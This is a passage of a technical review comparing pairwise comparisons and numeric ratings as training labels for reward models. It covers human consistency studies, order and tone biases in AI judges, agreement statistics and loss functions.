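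A comparison can also produce a winner when the answers hardly differ. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini scored two sets of answers, and the average scores differed by only 0.19 and 0.36 points out of 10. Neither difference was significant. Both models still picked winners when they compared the answers, and for many questions the winner changed when they judged the pair again. Landesberg's results also suggest caution with close pairs, since GPT-5's accuracy on the tied scores was 94.1% when the reference labels differed greatly but 66.3% when they differed slightly.

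Recent human evidence is more limited. In *EuroExec* (2026), the same evaluators scored AI answers to business problems against a rubric and also ranked them. The two orders were significantly positively correlated, so the formats are related, but they could still disagree on many pairs of answers. *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026) concerns judgements of visual appeal, not chatbot answers, but it shows how differently people can use the same scale. One annotator's average score was 2.30 out of 5 and another's was 3.65, and the share of scores at either end of the scale ranged from 10% to 81% across annotators. If a strict annotator rates one answer and a generous one rates the other, the worse answer can easily get the higher score. Someone who compares both answers applies the same standard to each, though annotators also differed in how often they called a tie, from never to about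 a quarter of the time.

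## How well human comparisons and ratings repeat

Developers who train on comparisons often assume that people compare more consistently than they score. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, gave this as their main reason for collecting comparisons. They trained simulated robots and game-playing agents on people's judgements of video clips one to two seconds long, and reported that people could much more easily give consistent comparisons than consistent scores. They published no measurements of consistency for either format.

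Christiano and colleagues tested comparisons against scores, using labels that a program supplied without mistakes. Comparisons worked much better for the robots, probably because the size of the rewards varied so much, and neither format was consistently better for the Atari games. The test measures how easily a reward model learns from perfect labels, not how consistent people are. Christiano and colleagues also assumed, rather than estimated, that people answer at random 10% of the time, however clear the difference between two clips. Someone like that would repeat even the easiest comparison only about 90% of the time.

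### Comparing and scoring the same items

Better evidence comes from experiments that test both formats on the same items. In *When is it Better to Compare than to Score?*, Shah, Parekh and colleagues (2014) ran seven such experiments on Amazon Mechanical Turk, with 100 people in each. They randomly assigned each person either to score items one at a time or to compare the same items in pairs. To make the formats comparable, they converted the scores into comparisons by checking which of two consecutive items had the higher score, and counted a tie as half an error. Five tasks had correct answers. The other two, on product taglines and search results, did not, so their "error" is the share of answers that conflicted with each other.

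Shah and colleagues report that comparing was much faster, but their times are for the whole task. The response counts in *Two-Sample Testing on Ranked Preference Data and the Role of Modeling Assumptions* (2020), which reanalyses six of the experiments, imply that people who compared made only half as many judgements. Dividing the median times by the number of judgements gives:

| Task | Error, comparisons | Error, scores | Seconds per comparison | Seconds per score |
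|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distances between cities | 17% | 46% | 11 | 19 |
| Pitch of piano notes | 20% | 31% | 13 | 13 |
| Spelling mistakes in a paragraph | 40% | 46% | 36 | 66 |
| Relevance of search results | 22% | 27% | 11 | 9 |
| Ages from photographs | 13% | 17% | 6 | 7 |
| Product taglines | 29% | 31% | 50 | 34 |

In the seventh task, estimating the areas of circles, the errors were 6% for comparisons and 18% for scores. Comparisons had the lower error in every task, but the size of the gap varies widely. It is widest for distances, where people can know that one city is further away than another without knowing either distance in miles. Taglines and search results are the tasks most like judging a chatbot's answers, and their gaps are only 2 and 5 points. Some of the smaller gaps could be due to chance. The age task produced about 500 answers in total, which gives its 4-point gap a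 standard error of at least 3 points.

A single comparison also took longer than a single score for taglines and search results, but comparing two items was still a quicker way to order them than scoring each one. Comparing two taglines took 50 seconds, while scoring both took 68.

In *Two-Sample Testing*, the answers from the two formats differed most clearly on the more subjective tasks (ages, search results and taglines). These tasks also had the smallest gaps in error, so people in the two groups may have favoured different items, not just made different numbers of mistakes.

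Kiritchenko and Mohammad (2017), in *Best-Worst Scaling More Reliable than Rating Scales*, compared best–worst scaling, in which a person picks the best and worst of four items, with a nine-point rating scale. Online workers used both formats to judge how positive or negative 3,207 English words and phrases were. Each format received the same total number of judgements, 20 times the number of terms. For each format, Kiritchenko and Mohammad randomly split the judgements into two halves, scored the terms from each half, and correlated the two rankings.

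The average correlation was 0.98 for best–worst scaling and 0.95 for ratings. Best–worst scaling needed 30% as many judgements as ratings did to reach 0.95. The difference in correlation was much larger for complicated phrases. For positive phrases that contain a negation, such as "nothing wrong", the correlation was 0.79 for best–worst scaling and 0.17 for ratings.

However, the same number of judgements doesn't necessarily take the same effort. A best–worst judgement covers four terms and gives the order of five of their six pairs, while a rating covers one term. Each term therefore appeared in 80 best–worst judgements but only 20 ratings. Kiritchenko and Mohammad don't report how long the judgements took. If a best–worst judgement takes more than about 3.3 times as long as a rating, best–worst judgements save no time.

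They also had workers rate 180 of the terms twice, at intervals from a few minutes to a few days. The second rating differed from the first 37% of the time, by an average of 1.27 points when it did, and changes were more common after longer intervals. They didn't run this test for best–worst scaling. The correlation for the rating dataset was still 0.95, because averaging ten people's ratings removes most of the noise. A reward model trained on one label per answer doesn't benefit from this averaging.

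### Where ratings did as well

Belz and Kow (2010), in *Comparing Rating Scales and Preference Judgements in Language Evaluation*, came closer to the task of judging chatbot answers, with three pairs of experiments on computer-generated text. The texts were Wikipedia passages, wind forecasts and short descriptions of furniture or faces. In each pair of experiments, one group rated single texts, while another saw two texts and moved a slider towards the better one. Belz and Kow measured how well people agreed on the ranking of the systems that wrote the texts, using Kendall's W, which runs from 0 to 1:

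| Texts | Criterion | W, ratings | W, comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia passages | Clarity | 0.54 | 0.72 |
| Wikipedia passages | Fluency | 0.76 | 0.73 |
| Wind forecasts | Clarity | 0.50 | 0.63 |
| Wind forecasts | Readability | 0.53 | 0.54 |
| Descriptions | Clarity | 0.47 | 0.57 |
| Descriptions | Fluency | 0.68 | 0.65 |

In all three experiments, comparisons produced better agreement than ratings on clarity, but they had no consistent advantage on fluency or readability. Belz and Kow suggest that people found clarity harder to judge in a single text. If so, having a second text to compare helps most when the criterion is vague.

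The small lead for ratings in the last row comes from the number of judges. Even if people rank at random, W averages one divided by the number of judges, and eight people rated the descriptions while 28 compared them. With $m$ judges, the average correlation between two people's rankings is

$$\frac{mW - 1}{m - 1}$$

which gives 0.63 for ratings and 0.64 for comparisons.

Ratings still lead on the fluency of the Wikipedia passages after this correction, because ten people judged in each format. Ratings also showed more significant differences between systems (27 of a possible 45, against 24 for comparisons), and individual judges were about equally consistent in both formats. But the comparisons were at a disadvantage, because people always compared a system's text with the human-written original and never compared two systems directly. The other two experiments favoured comparisons, with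 2.5 and 3.5 times as many of them as ratings. Belz and Kow say that people compare far more quickly than they rate, but give no times.

### Chatbot answers judged twice

None of these experiments asked the same people to repeat both kinds of judgement. Belz and Kow's measure of self-consistency compares a judge's rankings of the systems across different texts. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, point out that in the more widely used chatbot datasets, the same person seldom rates the same output twice.

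*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) repeated some of its comparisons. People judged pairs of answers to questions they had previously asked ChatGPT. Only one answer in each pair drew on personal information about them. They could call either answer slightly or much better, or say the two were about the same. Ten people returned three days later and judged 75 of their pairs again without seeing their earlier labels.

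They preferred the same answer both times in 68% of the pairs. They agreed with their first choice in 73.9% of the pairs they had first labelled "much better" and 58.6% of those they had first labelled "slightly better". The probit model predicts a difference in this direction, but with only 46 and 29 pairs in the two groups, it could be due to chance. If we ignore ties and assume that every pair was equally hard, people who pick the answer they favour 80% of the time would repeat their choice in 68% of pairs, because $0.8^2 + 0.2^2 = 0.68$.

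Ghafouri and colleagues looked for repeated ratings in PRISM, a dataset in which people scored chatbot answers from 0 to 100. They found 683 cases where the same person had rated two nearly identical exchanges, and the scores differed by at least 15 points in 136 (20%) of them. They also report an average difference of 23.7 points across all 683 cases, which is hard to reconcile with four fifths of the differences being below 15. One person gave scores of 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions to an exchange in which the user wrote "Hello" and the chatbot offered to help. Another 43 examples also involved identical exchanges, but Ghafouri and colleagues picked them from among the ratings that had changed, so they can't be used to estimate how often people change a rating.

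Two other projects repeated a few ratings. In *Designing a Robust LLM-Based Evaluation System for Agentic AI in Drug Discovery* (2026), people rated AI answers to five questions twice. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), people judged how similar two AI answers were, rather than how good they were, and later saw some pairs again in reverse order.

| Source | Format | Interval | Labels that changed |
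|---|---|---|---|
| *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* | Comparison | Three days | 32% changed sides |
| Ghafouri and colleagues | Rating, 0 to 100 | Varied | 20% moved by at least 15 points |
| *Designing a Robust LLM-Based Evaluation System* | Rating | Not stated | 18% changed |
| *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity* | Similarity, five points | "Substantial" | None moved by more than one point |

The last column of the table has a different definition in every row, so the apparently greater stability of ratings over comparisons may not be real. The formats would not be comparable even if the definitions were identical.

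### Why raw agreement misleads

Someone who labels at random will repeat a two-option comparison half the time. On a seven-point scale that they use evenly, they will repeat a rating only one time in seven, or 14%. Cohen's kappa allows for this:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement we would expect if the two sets of labels were unrelated. Kappa is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement.

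The 68% in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* gives a kappa of $(0.68 - 0.5)/(1 - 0.5)$, or 0.36, if we treat the task as having two equally likely options. In *Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked* (2026), two people who graded a language model's output on a five-level scale also agreed 68% of the time, but their kappa was 0.54, which implies chance agreement of about 30%. (Another passage in the paper gives 0.45, which would imply 42%.)

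A kappa of 0.36 probably understates how well the comparisons repeat, because people could also answer "about the same" the second time. If they did so in 18% of cases, as in the study as a whole, answers would match by chance only 41% of the time, and kappa would be 0.46. Kappa therefore depends on how a study counts ties. For ratings, it also depends on how much of the scale people use. If half of all ratings are 6 out of 7 and the other half are 7, chance agreement is 50%, the same as for a comparison without ties.

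Agreement "within one point" is an even weaker standard. On a five-point scale, two random ratings are within one point of each other 52% of the time. In *LUNAR* (2026), two people who rated how human-like some queries sounded gave identical ratings to 72.9% of them and were never more than one point apart. Two people who chose between 4 and 5 by tossing a coin would also never be more than one point apart.

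Kappa can be low despite high agreement when nearly all the labels are the same. In a check for *PairPref* (2026), one person accepted all 200 items and another accepted 199. They agreed on 99.5% of the items, but their kappa was 0 because the agreement expected by chance, given how many items each accepted, was also 99.5%.

Kappa also doesn't correct for how close the answers are. Suppose Ruth's judgement of an answer varies with a standard deviation of half a point, whether she is rating or comparing. When she compares two answers, the noise in the difference is about 0.71 points. Her chances of giving the same label again would be:

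| True gap between the answers | Same comparison | Same rating, in whole points |
|---|---|---|
| 0 points | 50% | 49% |
| 1 point | 86% | 49% |
| 2 points | Over 99% | 49% |

The last column averages over answers that fall anywhere between two whole numbers. Ruth is equally noisy in all three rows, but kappa for her comparisons rises from 0 to 0.99. A researcher who tested her on close pairs would call her comparisons unstable, and one who used pairs two points apart would call them almost perfect.

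A developer can therefore make comparisons look more stable by choosing pairs of very different quality. For each person, *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* used the 15 pairs with the largest relevant differences out of 100 candidates, so its comparisons may repeat better than comparisons of ordinary pairs. Finding out which format is more stable would require the same people to rate and compare the same answers twice, which none of the studies in the table did.

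### Generous and strict raters

We can describe a person's rating as

$$\text{rating} = a + b v + \text{noise}$$

where $v$ is the quality of the answer, $a$ is the person's generosity and $b$ is how widely they spread their scores. Generosity cancels out when one person rates both answers, but not when two people rate one each.

Suppose one answer is half a point better than another, and the noise in each rating has a standard deviation of half a point. Ignoring rounding, a person who rates both answers will score the better one higher 76% of the time. If different people rate the two answers, and their generosity varies with a standard deviation of half a point too, that falls to 69%. A direct comparison with the same noise would still favor the better answer 76% of the time.

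Belz and Kow saw this effect in their ratings of the furniture and face descriptions, which people gave by moving an unmarked slider. The clarity scores depended more on who was judging than on which system had written the description. The effect of the judge almost vanished in the comparisons. But the raters agreed fairly well on the order of the systems, which suggests that much of their disagreement was about where on the slider to put a text of a given quality.

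A developer can remove differences in generosity by subtracting each person's average rating from their ratings. This works if everyone rates many answers of similar average quality. Otherwise, a person who received poor answers will look strict, and the correction will raise those answers' scores too much.

Differences in how generously people score are probably not the only reason ratings are noisy. In the visual appeal judgements from *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor*, individual annotators' rankings correlated with the group's consensus at 0.71 to 0.87 when they rated items and 0.78 to 0.92 when they compared them. Generosity can't explain this gap, because scoring every item higher or lower doesn't change a person's ranking. The gap may be partly because some annotators gave mostly the lowest or highest score, which left many items tied.

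Scale use can also make people look more or less consistent than they are. In a second dataset, PluriHarms, people rated how harmful prompts were from 0 to 100. Ghafouri and colleagues found that the less consistent half of annotators gave ratings 13 points lower on average. Removing the inconsistent annotators changed the majority verdict for 18.6% of prompts. Ghafouri and colleagues see this as evidence that inconsistency is biased towards permissive judgements. But someone who rates nearly every prompt close to 100 has little room to contradict themselves, so removing inconsistent annotators may partly select for people who use the top of the scale.

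Ratings can be very reliable, and people sometimes use a scale in much the same way. In *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026), nine people rated 300 AI answers, and the average correlation between pairs of raters was 0.967. Their average ratings had an absolute agreement of 0.996, which implies about 0.965 for a single rater. This measure would have been lower if some raters had been much stricter than others. However, high agreement is easier to reach when the answers vary widely in quality.

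Personal habits also affect comparisons. In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor*, some annotators picked option A 53% of the time and others 70%. Asking how much better an answer is makes scale use a problem again, because people differ in what they mean by "slightly" and "much". *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* trained and tested its model only on the "much better" pairs because these had repeated more consistently. That gives extra weight to people who readily choose "much better".

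### Noise against information and time

Like prices, ratings show the size of a difference as well as its direction, so comparisons must be less noisy to be as accurate. Shah and colleagues prove that the more accurate format depends on the noise in each and on the range of true scores, but not on the number of items or judgements. *Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons* (2015), their longer paper, draws the same conclusion. They advise trying both formats on a few items with known answers and measuring the noise before choosing.

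The theorem doesn't locate the cut-off, because its limits on the error of comparisons are very loose. If true scores lie within one point of the average and comparisons have a noise of one point, the upper limit is more than 500 million times the lower one. But we can work out a simple case with the measure of precision used earlier for prices and choices. Let $s_r$ be the noise in one rating and $s_c$ the noise in a comparison. The precision with which two ratings and one comparison measure the difference between two answers is

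$$\text{two ratings: } \frac{1}{2s_r^2} \qquad \text{one comparison: at most } \frac{2}{\pi s_c^2}$$

A comparison gives the most information about the gap between two answers when they are equally good. In that case it gives more than two ratings do if $s_c$ is below about $1.13\,s_r$. If people compared by silently rating both answers and subtracting, $s_c$ would be $1.41\,s_r$, and the ratings would give more information. Comparing therefore has to be at least 20% less noisy than rating and subtracting to be more informative than the ratings. The requirement becomes stricter as the gap grows. When the true gap is twice the noise in a comparison, $s_c$ has to be below about half of $s_r$.

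Shah and colleagues' results fall on both sides of this line. If we assume that every pair within a task was equally hard, their error rates imply that $s_c$ was about $0.83\,s_r$ for piano notes and $1.20\,s_r$ for ages. One comparison then gives about 1.4 times the precision of two scores for the notes, but only 0.55 times for the ages. But comparing two ages took about 6 seconds and estimating both took 14, so an hour of comparisons would still yield about 25% more precision than an hour of estimates.

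Shah and colleagues also tested how accurately they could recover the true values from five people's answers in each format. For distances, comparisons had about half the squared error of scores (0.168 against 0.330), and for piano notes their error was slightly lower. For spelling mistakes, scores had the slightly lower error (0.350 against 0.358), but the difference was far smaller than the variation between runs. Comparisons still ranked the paragraphs by number of mistakes more accurately, with a rank correlation with the truth of 0.28 against 0.13 for scores. The people who counted mistakes also made twice as many judgements as those who compared paragraphs, and spent 3.6 times as long on them.

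Comparing chatbot answers instead of rating them may save less time than it does with photographs. A person can compare two photographs at a glance but has to read two long answers before comparing them, and Fageot, Grossglauser and colleagues (2026), in *The Benefits of Diversity*, argue that keeping two texts in mind is more demanding than rating one. If reading takes up most of the time, a comparison takes about as long as two ratings and is more useful than them only if its noise is low enough.

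## How AI judges' comparisons and scores hold up under irrelevant changes

Many of the labels used to train reward models now come from language models, which are cheaper and faster than people. Developers ask these AI judges for scores and comparisons much as they would ask people. Bansal and colleagues, for example, did this with GPT-3.5-Turbo. *TrustRoboReward* (Wang, Zhan and colleagues, 2026) used GPT-5-mini to score and compare robot videos, and answers to questions about them, for a reward model that evaluates robots. In about 20% of the pairs, the scores favoured one item and the comparison favoured the other. A reward model can pick up the tendencies of the judge that labels its data. With AI judges, researchers can also change one irrelevant feature of an answer and ask again, which is laborious with people.

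### Rewording the losing answer

Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, ran this experiment on MT-Bench, a set of 80 questions that six chatbots had answered. A judge first chose between two answers to the same question. Another model, o3-mini, then rewrote the losing answer to make it more assertive, long-winded or flattering. It was told to leave facts, figures and any errors unchanged. Tripathi and colleagues counted a flip if the judge now preferred the rewritten answer.

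In the comparison format, the judge saw each pair in both orders, and Tripathi and colleagues combined the two results. In the scoring format, the judge scored each answer from 1 to 7, and the answer with the higher score won. The researchers also tested pairs of equally good answers, where the right verdict is a tie. These pairs came from a second dataset, in which a program could check whether an answer followed three formatting instructions.

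| Judge | Flips, comparisons | Flips, scores | Ties between equal answers, comparisons | Ties between equal answers, scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 33% | 9% | 2% | 85% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 38% | 9% | 3% | 93% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 38% | 10% | 7% | 87% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 32% | 9% | 7% | 88% |

The AI judges' comparisons flipped about 35% of the time and their scores about 9%. The averages were almost the same for every kind of rewording, and the large judges did no better than the small ones.

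Some of these flips may not be mistakes. MT-Bench has no answer key, and o3-mini may have improved the weaker chatbots' prose while changing its tone. Tripathi and colleagues say they measured changes from the judge's first verdict, not the judge's accuracy. They don't report a control in which o3-mini reworded the losing answer without adding any of the three features.

### Do the two flip rates measure the same thing?

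An irrelevant change can reverse a close comparison without changing coarse scores. Suppose a judge thinks one answer is worth 5.1 and another 5.3, and giving the first an assertive tone adds 0.3 points in either format. In a comparison, the first answer rises to 5.4 and wins. In whole-number scores, both answers get a 5 before and after the change, so they stay tied. A change worth less than one point can never turn a loss into a win in whole-number scores, because the losing answer's score would have to rise by at least two points.

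Tripathi and colleagues tried to avoid this by averaging the possible scores, weighted by the probability the judge gave each one. Such averages would rarely be identical for two different answers, yet the table shows ties in 85% to 93% of the equal pairs. Either the scores were rounded, or the judges put nearly all their probability on a single score.

Ties also complicate the count, because a pair whose scores tie at the start has no losing answer to rewrite, and the paper doesn't explain what happened to such pairs. If half of all pairs tied and were counted as not flipping, a 9% flip rate overall would be an 18% flip rate among pairs that had a loser. The gap between 35% and 9% therefore probably exaggerates the difference in how strongly tone affects the judge.

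A further test avoids most of this difficulty. Tripathi and colleagues paired an answer that followed all three formatting instructions with one that broke one, two or three of them, and then made only the worse answer more assertive. A verdict counts as correct only if the better answer wins outright. When tone outweighs a broken instruction, the comparison favors the worse answer, and rounded scores either do the same or produce a tie, which is also wrong. So if tone carried the same weight in both formats, rounding could not make the scores more accurate than the comparisons. Yet the comparisons became much less accurate, especially when the worse answer broke only one or two instructions, while the scores stayed about as accurate as before. Tone therefore seems to carry more weight in comparisons, at least for the two large judges in this test.

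### Why a comparison might magnify a superficial difference

*The Comparative Trap* (Jeong, Park and colleagues, 2024) had already reported a similar result and suggested an explanation. It gives the example of an interviewer choosing between Alice and Bob for a research engineering job. Bob has the stronger technical skills, but Alice speaks more fluently, and her fluency stands out when the interviewer considers them side by side. An interviewer who assessed each candidate separately against the job description would have less reason to notice it. The paper cites psychological studies from the 1970s in which people simplified complex decisions by using only some of the information.

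Their main test used 319 pairs from LLMBar-Adversarial, in which the worse answer looks polished but doesn't follow the instruction. They also tested 358 ordinary pairs from another benchmark, RewardBench-Chat. Both tests used probability-weighted scores, which make ties unlikely. The last column below, calculated from their results, gives the share of adversarial pairs in a dataset at which the two formats would be equally accurate.

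| Judge | Trick pairs, scores | Trick pairs, comparisons | Ordinary pairs, scores | Ordinary pairs, comparisons | Break-even share of trick pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 52% | 36% | 76% | 88% | 43% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 78% | 68% | 92% | 96% | 29% |
| GPT-4 | 83% | 78% | 89% | 96% | 59% |
| GPT-4o | 88% | 86% | 90% | 94% | 66% |

Noise can't explain why GPT-3.5-Turbo's comparisons were right only 36% of the time, because guessing would be right half the time. The comparisons were biased towards the worse answer. Its scores didn't show this bias, but they were right only 52% of the time, so they barely distinguished better answers from worse ones. GPT-4o's scores were right on only six more of the 319 trick pairs than its comparisons were.

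Every judge was more accurate on the ordinary pairs when comparing answers than when scoring them. A developer whose data contain few polished but wrong answers would therefore get better labels from comparisons. That could change during training, though, because training a chatbot with a reward model reinforces whatever answers the reward model overrates. Tripathi and colleagues showed how this might affect a leaderboard by making the answers of the three lowest-ranked chatbots more assertive. Those chatbots rose sharply in a ranking based on comparisons and much less in one based on scores.

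Jeong and colleagues read the judge's explanations for 100 verdicts that wrongly favored the worse answer and found that 64 correctly described that answer's flaw. This suggests that the bias lies largely in how the judge weighs the flaws it identifies.

They also tested the explanation by having the judge analyse each answer separately before comparing the two. This raised accuracy on the trick pairs from 36% to 54% for GPT-3.5-Turbo and from 68% to 78% for GPT-4o-mini. When the judge analysed each answer with both in view, accuracy rose only to 38% and 69%. So these two judges benefited from analysing the answers separately, not just from writing more before deciding. GPT-4o scored 86% with either method, the same as in an ordinary comparison.

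### What newer judges do

The shrinking gap in Jeong and colleagues' table suggests that stronger judges are harder to distract. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) offer some support in *Reliability without Validity*. They had 21 judges, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, compare answers on MT-Bench. The correlation between the difference in length and the verdict was below 0.011 for every judge. But they used existing answers and didn't pad any of them. A judge that overrated padding could still show no correlation if the longer answers were slightly worse in other ways. They also didn't test the effect of tone, or judges that give scores.

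Even capable AI judges can identify a flaw when two options are shown in one order but choose the flawed option when the order is reversed. In *Tampered ML* (2026), judges chose between an original machine-learning research design and a version with a planted flaw. Some judges changed their choice when the order was reversed. When Claude Opus 4.6 did this, its explanation for the correct choice identified the planted flaw 92% of the time.

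### Order effects

The order of two answers is the easiest irrelevant feature to change, and changing it often changes the verdict. In *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025), swapping the answers produced inconsistent verdicts in 25% of pairs for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, 44% for a small Qwen model and 76% for Llama 3 8B. *LLMAdBench* (2026), a benchmark about advertising in chatbot answers, reports an average inconsistency rate of 31% across eight judges, and 24% for the best of them.

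These rates combine bias with noise, since some verdicts would have changed even if the order had stayed the same. Norman and colleagues measured the two separately. Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen 3 8B gave almost the same verdicts when they saw the same pairs again, with reliability above 0.95, but both strongly favoured one position. Qwen's share of wins for one position was 19 percentage points from one half. If it never called a tie, its verdict must have changed with the order for at least 38% of pairs, because a pair judged the same way in both orders gives each position one win.

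A small net lean is less informative, because a judge that favours the first answer in some pairs and the second in equally many others has no net lean, however often its verdicts change when the answers are swapped. Claude Opus 4.6 was within half a percentage point of an even split in Norman and colleagues' test, but it was among the judges with the most visible order effects in *Tampered ML*.

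The direction of order bias can also depend on the task. Brocai and Becker (2026), in *Pair Difficulty Matters*, had GPT-5.4-mini compare school texts by how easy they were to understand, and student essays by quality. When swapping the two texts changed its verdict, it favoured whichever came first 97% of the time for the school texts and 3% for the essays. GPT-4o-mini leaned towards the first answer in *The Coin Flip Judge?* and towards the second in *BayesJudge* (2026). A developer therefore can't use a judge's order bias on one task to correct its verdicts on another.

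The usual remedy is to ask in both orders. Chen, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation*, for example, do so and average the two results. We can add an order bias $\beta$ to the Bradley–Terry model to see what this achieves. If answer A is better than B by $\Delta$, its chances of winning are

$$\text{A first: } \sigma(\Delta + \beta) \qquad \text{A second: } \sigma(\Delta - \beta)$$

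With a utility gap of $\Delta = 1$ and an order bias of $\beta = 2$, A wins 95% of the time when it comes first and 27% when it comes second. A is the better answer and still wins 61% of the time on average, but it would win 73% without the order bias. A reward model fitted to the averaged labels would infer a gap of 0.45 instead of 1. Asking in both orders stops the labels from favouring a position, but the bias then acts like extra noise and shrinks the inferred utilities. If the judge reports probabilities, a developer can instead average the log-odds, which are $\Delta+\beta$ and $\Delta-\beta$, and recover the gap of 1 exactly. This works only if this model of the judge is right and $\beta$ is the same in both orders.

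The formula also explains why order matters most when answers are close. Without noise, the verdict changes with the order only when the gap is smaller than $\beta$. In Brocai and Becker's experiment with school texts, GPT-5.4-mini kept its verdict in 66% of the closest quarter of pairs and 96% of the furthest quarter. They argue that changes in close pairs do little damage to a ranking. Gemma 3 4B kept its verdict in only 22% of all pairs, but its ranking correlated with the teachers' ranking at 0.68. GPT-5.4-nano kept its verdict in 78% of pairs, and its correlation was only slightly higher, at 0.69.

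That is reassuring for a ranking in which each text takes part in many comparisons. But in a typical reward-modelling dataset each answer appears in only one comparison, so a pair whose verdict changes with the order has no usable winner. Some developers therefore try to train the judge to be more consistent. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) describes a training method that rewards a judge both for being correct and for reaching the same verdict in both orders.

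Presenting the answers in both orders doesn't remove the effect of tone, because an assertive answer is equally assertive in either position. Tripathi and colleagues still found a 35% flip rate after combining both orders.

### Evidence in favour of comparisons

*TrustRoboReward* reports evidence in favour of comparisons instead. Wang and colleagues checked their 4-billion-parameter reward model against human judgements of 1,000 test items. The correlation was 0.55 when the model compared items and 0.42 when it scored them. The model's training included comparisons, but that probably doesn't fully explain the difference, because RoboReward, an earlier model trained only on scores, also did better by comparison (0.49 against 0.38).

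This doesn't contradict the results on distracting features, since Wang and colleagues did not add any, and Jeong and colleagues also found comparisons more accurate on ordinary pairs. Wang and colleagues used robot videos and answers about them, not general chatbot answers. The scores had only five levels, so ties may have lowered their correlation. The human judgements were preference ratings, which may resemble comparisons more than scores.

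For text, the evidence is mixed. *Measuring Scalar Constructs in Social Science with LLMs* (2025) reports that scores were at least as good as comparisons on three datasets, including one on fear in texts about immigration. The scores were probability-weighted averages from judges that had seen five worked examples. In Landesberg's experiment with GPT-5, comparisons did better than scores when the judge had to pick the better of two answers.

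### From AI judges to people

Scoring answers one at a time prevents errors caused by the order of two answers or the quality of the other answer, because the judge sees only one. Tripathi and colleagues report in their appendix that when Llama 3 models ranked three answers from another dataset, replacing the third answer reversed the models' preference between the other two in 7% to 17% of cases. Comparisons protect against errors that arise when a scale is too coarse to show a real difference or when judges use the scale differently.

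The last of these protections matters more for people, who differ in how generously they score, than for a single AI judge, which is equally strict with every answer apart from noise. *Measuring Scalar Constructs in Social Science with LLMs* cites earlier work in which people were more accurate with comparisons for similar reasons, and reports no such advantage for language models. So an experiment in which an AI judge does better with scores than with comparisons is weak evidence that people would too.

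It is also uncertain whether superficial features influence people more when they compare answers than when they score them. The job-interview explanation predicts that they do, but the prominence effect suggests otherwise. Under that effect, people give the more important attribute extra weight when they choose. Someone who thinks that following instructions matters most should then be less forgiving of a broken instruction in a comparison than in a score, and let tone decide only when the answers are otherwise equal. Bansal and colleagues' example of the fill-in-the-blank question fits the job-interview explanation better, but one example isn't enough to show which is right. Tripathi and colleagues have published their data, so researchers could test this by having people judge the same reworded answers in both formats.

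## Reward models trained on ratings, comparisons and both

A developer needs both ratings and comparisons of the same answers to find out which make better training data. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024) released such a dataset in *HelpSteer2-Preference* and trained reward models on each format and on both. The two formats did about equally well, and combining them did slightly better. That result depends on how they collected and filtered the labels, and on how they built preference strength into the training objective.

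### The same answers with both kinds of label

Annotators saw a prompt with two answers. They rated each answer on five-point scales for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. Then they chose the better answer, said whether it was slightly better, better or much better, and gave a reason. They could reject both answers as invalid but could not call a tie. Three to five people labelled each pair.

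The same people gave both labels in one sitting, with both answers in view, so they had little opportunity to contradict themselves. Their preferences, on a scale from −3 to 3, correlated at 0.90 with the difference in helpfulness ratings. About 20% of pairs were tied in only one format, compared with 45% in Bansal and colleagues' human data, where different people gave the ratings and the comparisons. The dataset is therefore good for comparing training methods, but less useful for studying how rating an answer in isolation differs from comparing it with another.

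In comparisons, annotators favoured the second answer about 5 percentage points more often than the first. The helpfulness ratings also favoured the second answer by almost the same amount, so the difference isn't specific to comparisons. Either the second answers were better on average or the order affected both formats.

For each pair, Wang and colleagues kept the three preference labels closest to one another and rounded their average. They dropped the 10% of pairs whose three labels were more than two points apart and the 22% whose average rounded to zero, which left 7,118 pairs. Agreement, measured by a version of kappa that penalises large disagreements more heavily, rose from 0.49 to 0.88.

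Much of this rise is automatic, because the procedure removes disagreement. Suppose five people label a pair −3, −1, 1, 2 and 2. The three closest labels are 1, 2 and 2, so the dataset records that the second answer is "better". The average of all five labels is 0.2, which rounds to zero, so the pair would have been removed if all five had been used.

The filter also leaves only pairs in which the three labels that Wang and colleagues kept agree on the winner. Three labels within two points of one another can favour different answers only if each label is 1 or −1, and their average then rounds to zero, which excludes the pair. The experiments therefore compare the formats after most of the visible noise about which answer is better has gone.

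### Six ways to train on the labels

The usual Bradley–Terry loss depends only on which answer the rater preferred. Researchers have proposed several ways to also use the strength of that preference. Let $\Delta$ be the reward model's score for the preferred answer minus its score for the other, and let $m$ be 1 for "slightly better", 2 for "better" and 3 for "much better".

| Objective | Loss for one pair |
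|---|---|
| Regression on ratings | $(\hat y_1 - y_1)^2 + (\hat y_2 - y_2)^2$ |
| Bradley–Terry | $-\log \sigma(\Delta)$ |
| Bradley–Terry with a margin | $-\log \sigma(\Delta - m)$ |
| Bradley–Terry with a weight | $-m \log \sigma(\Delta)$ |
| Soft label | $-p\log\sigma(\Delta) - (1-p)\log\sigma(-\Delta)$ |
| Ordinal | $-\log\big[\sigma(\zeta_{m+1}-\Delta) - \sigma(\zeta_m-\Delta)\big]$ |

In the first row, $y$ is a rating and $\hat y$ is the model's prediction of it. The margin comes from Meta's Llama 2. Wang and colleagues introduced the weight, which has the same effect as showing the model a "much better" pair three times.

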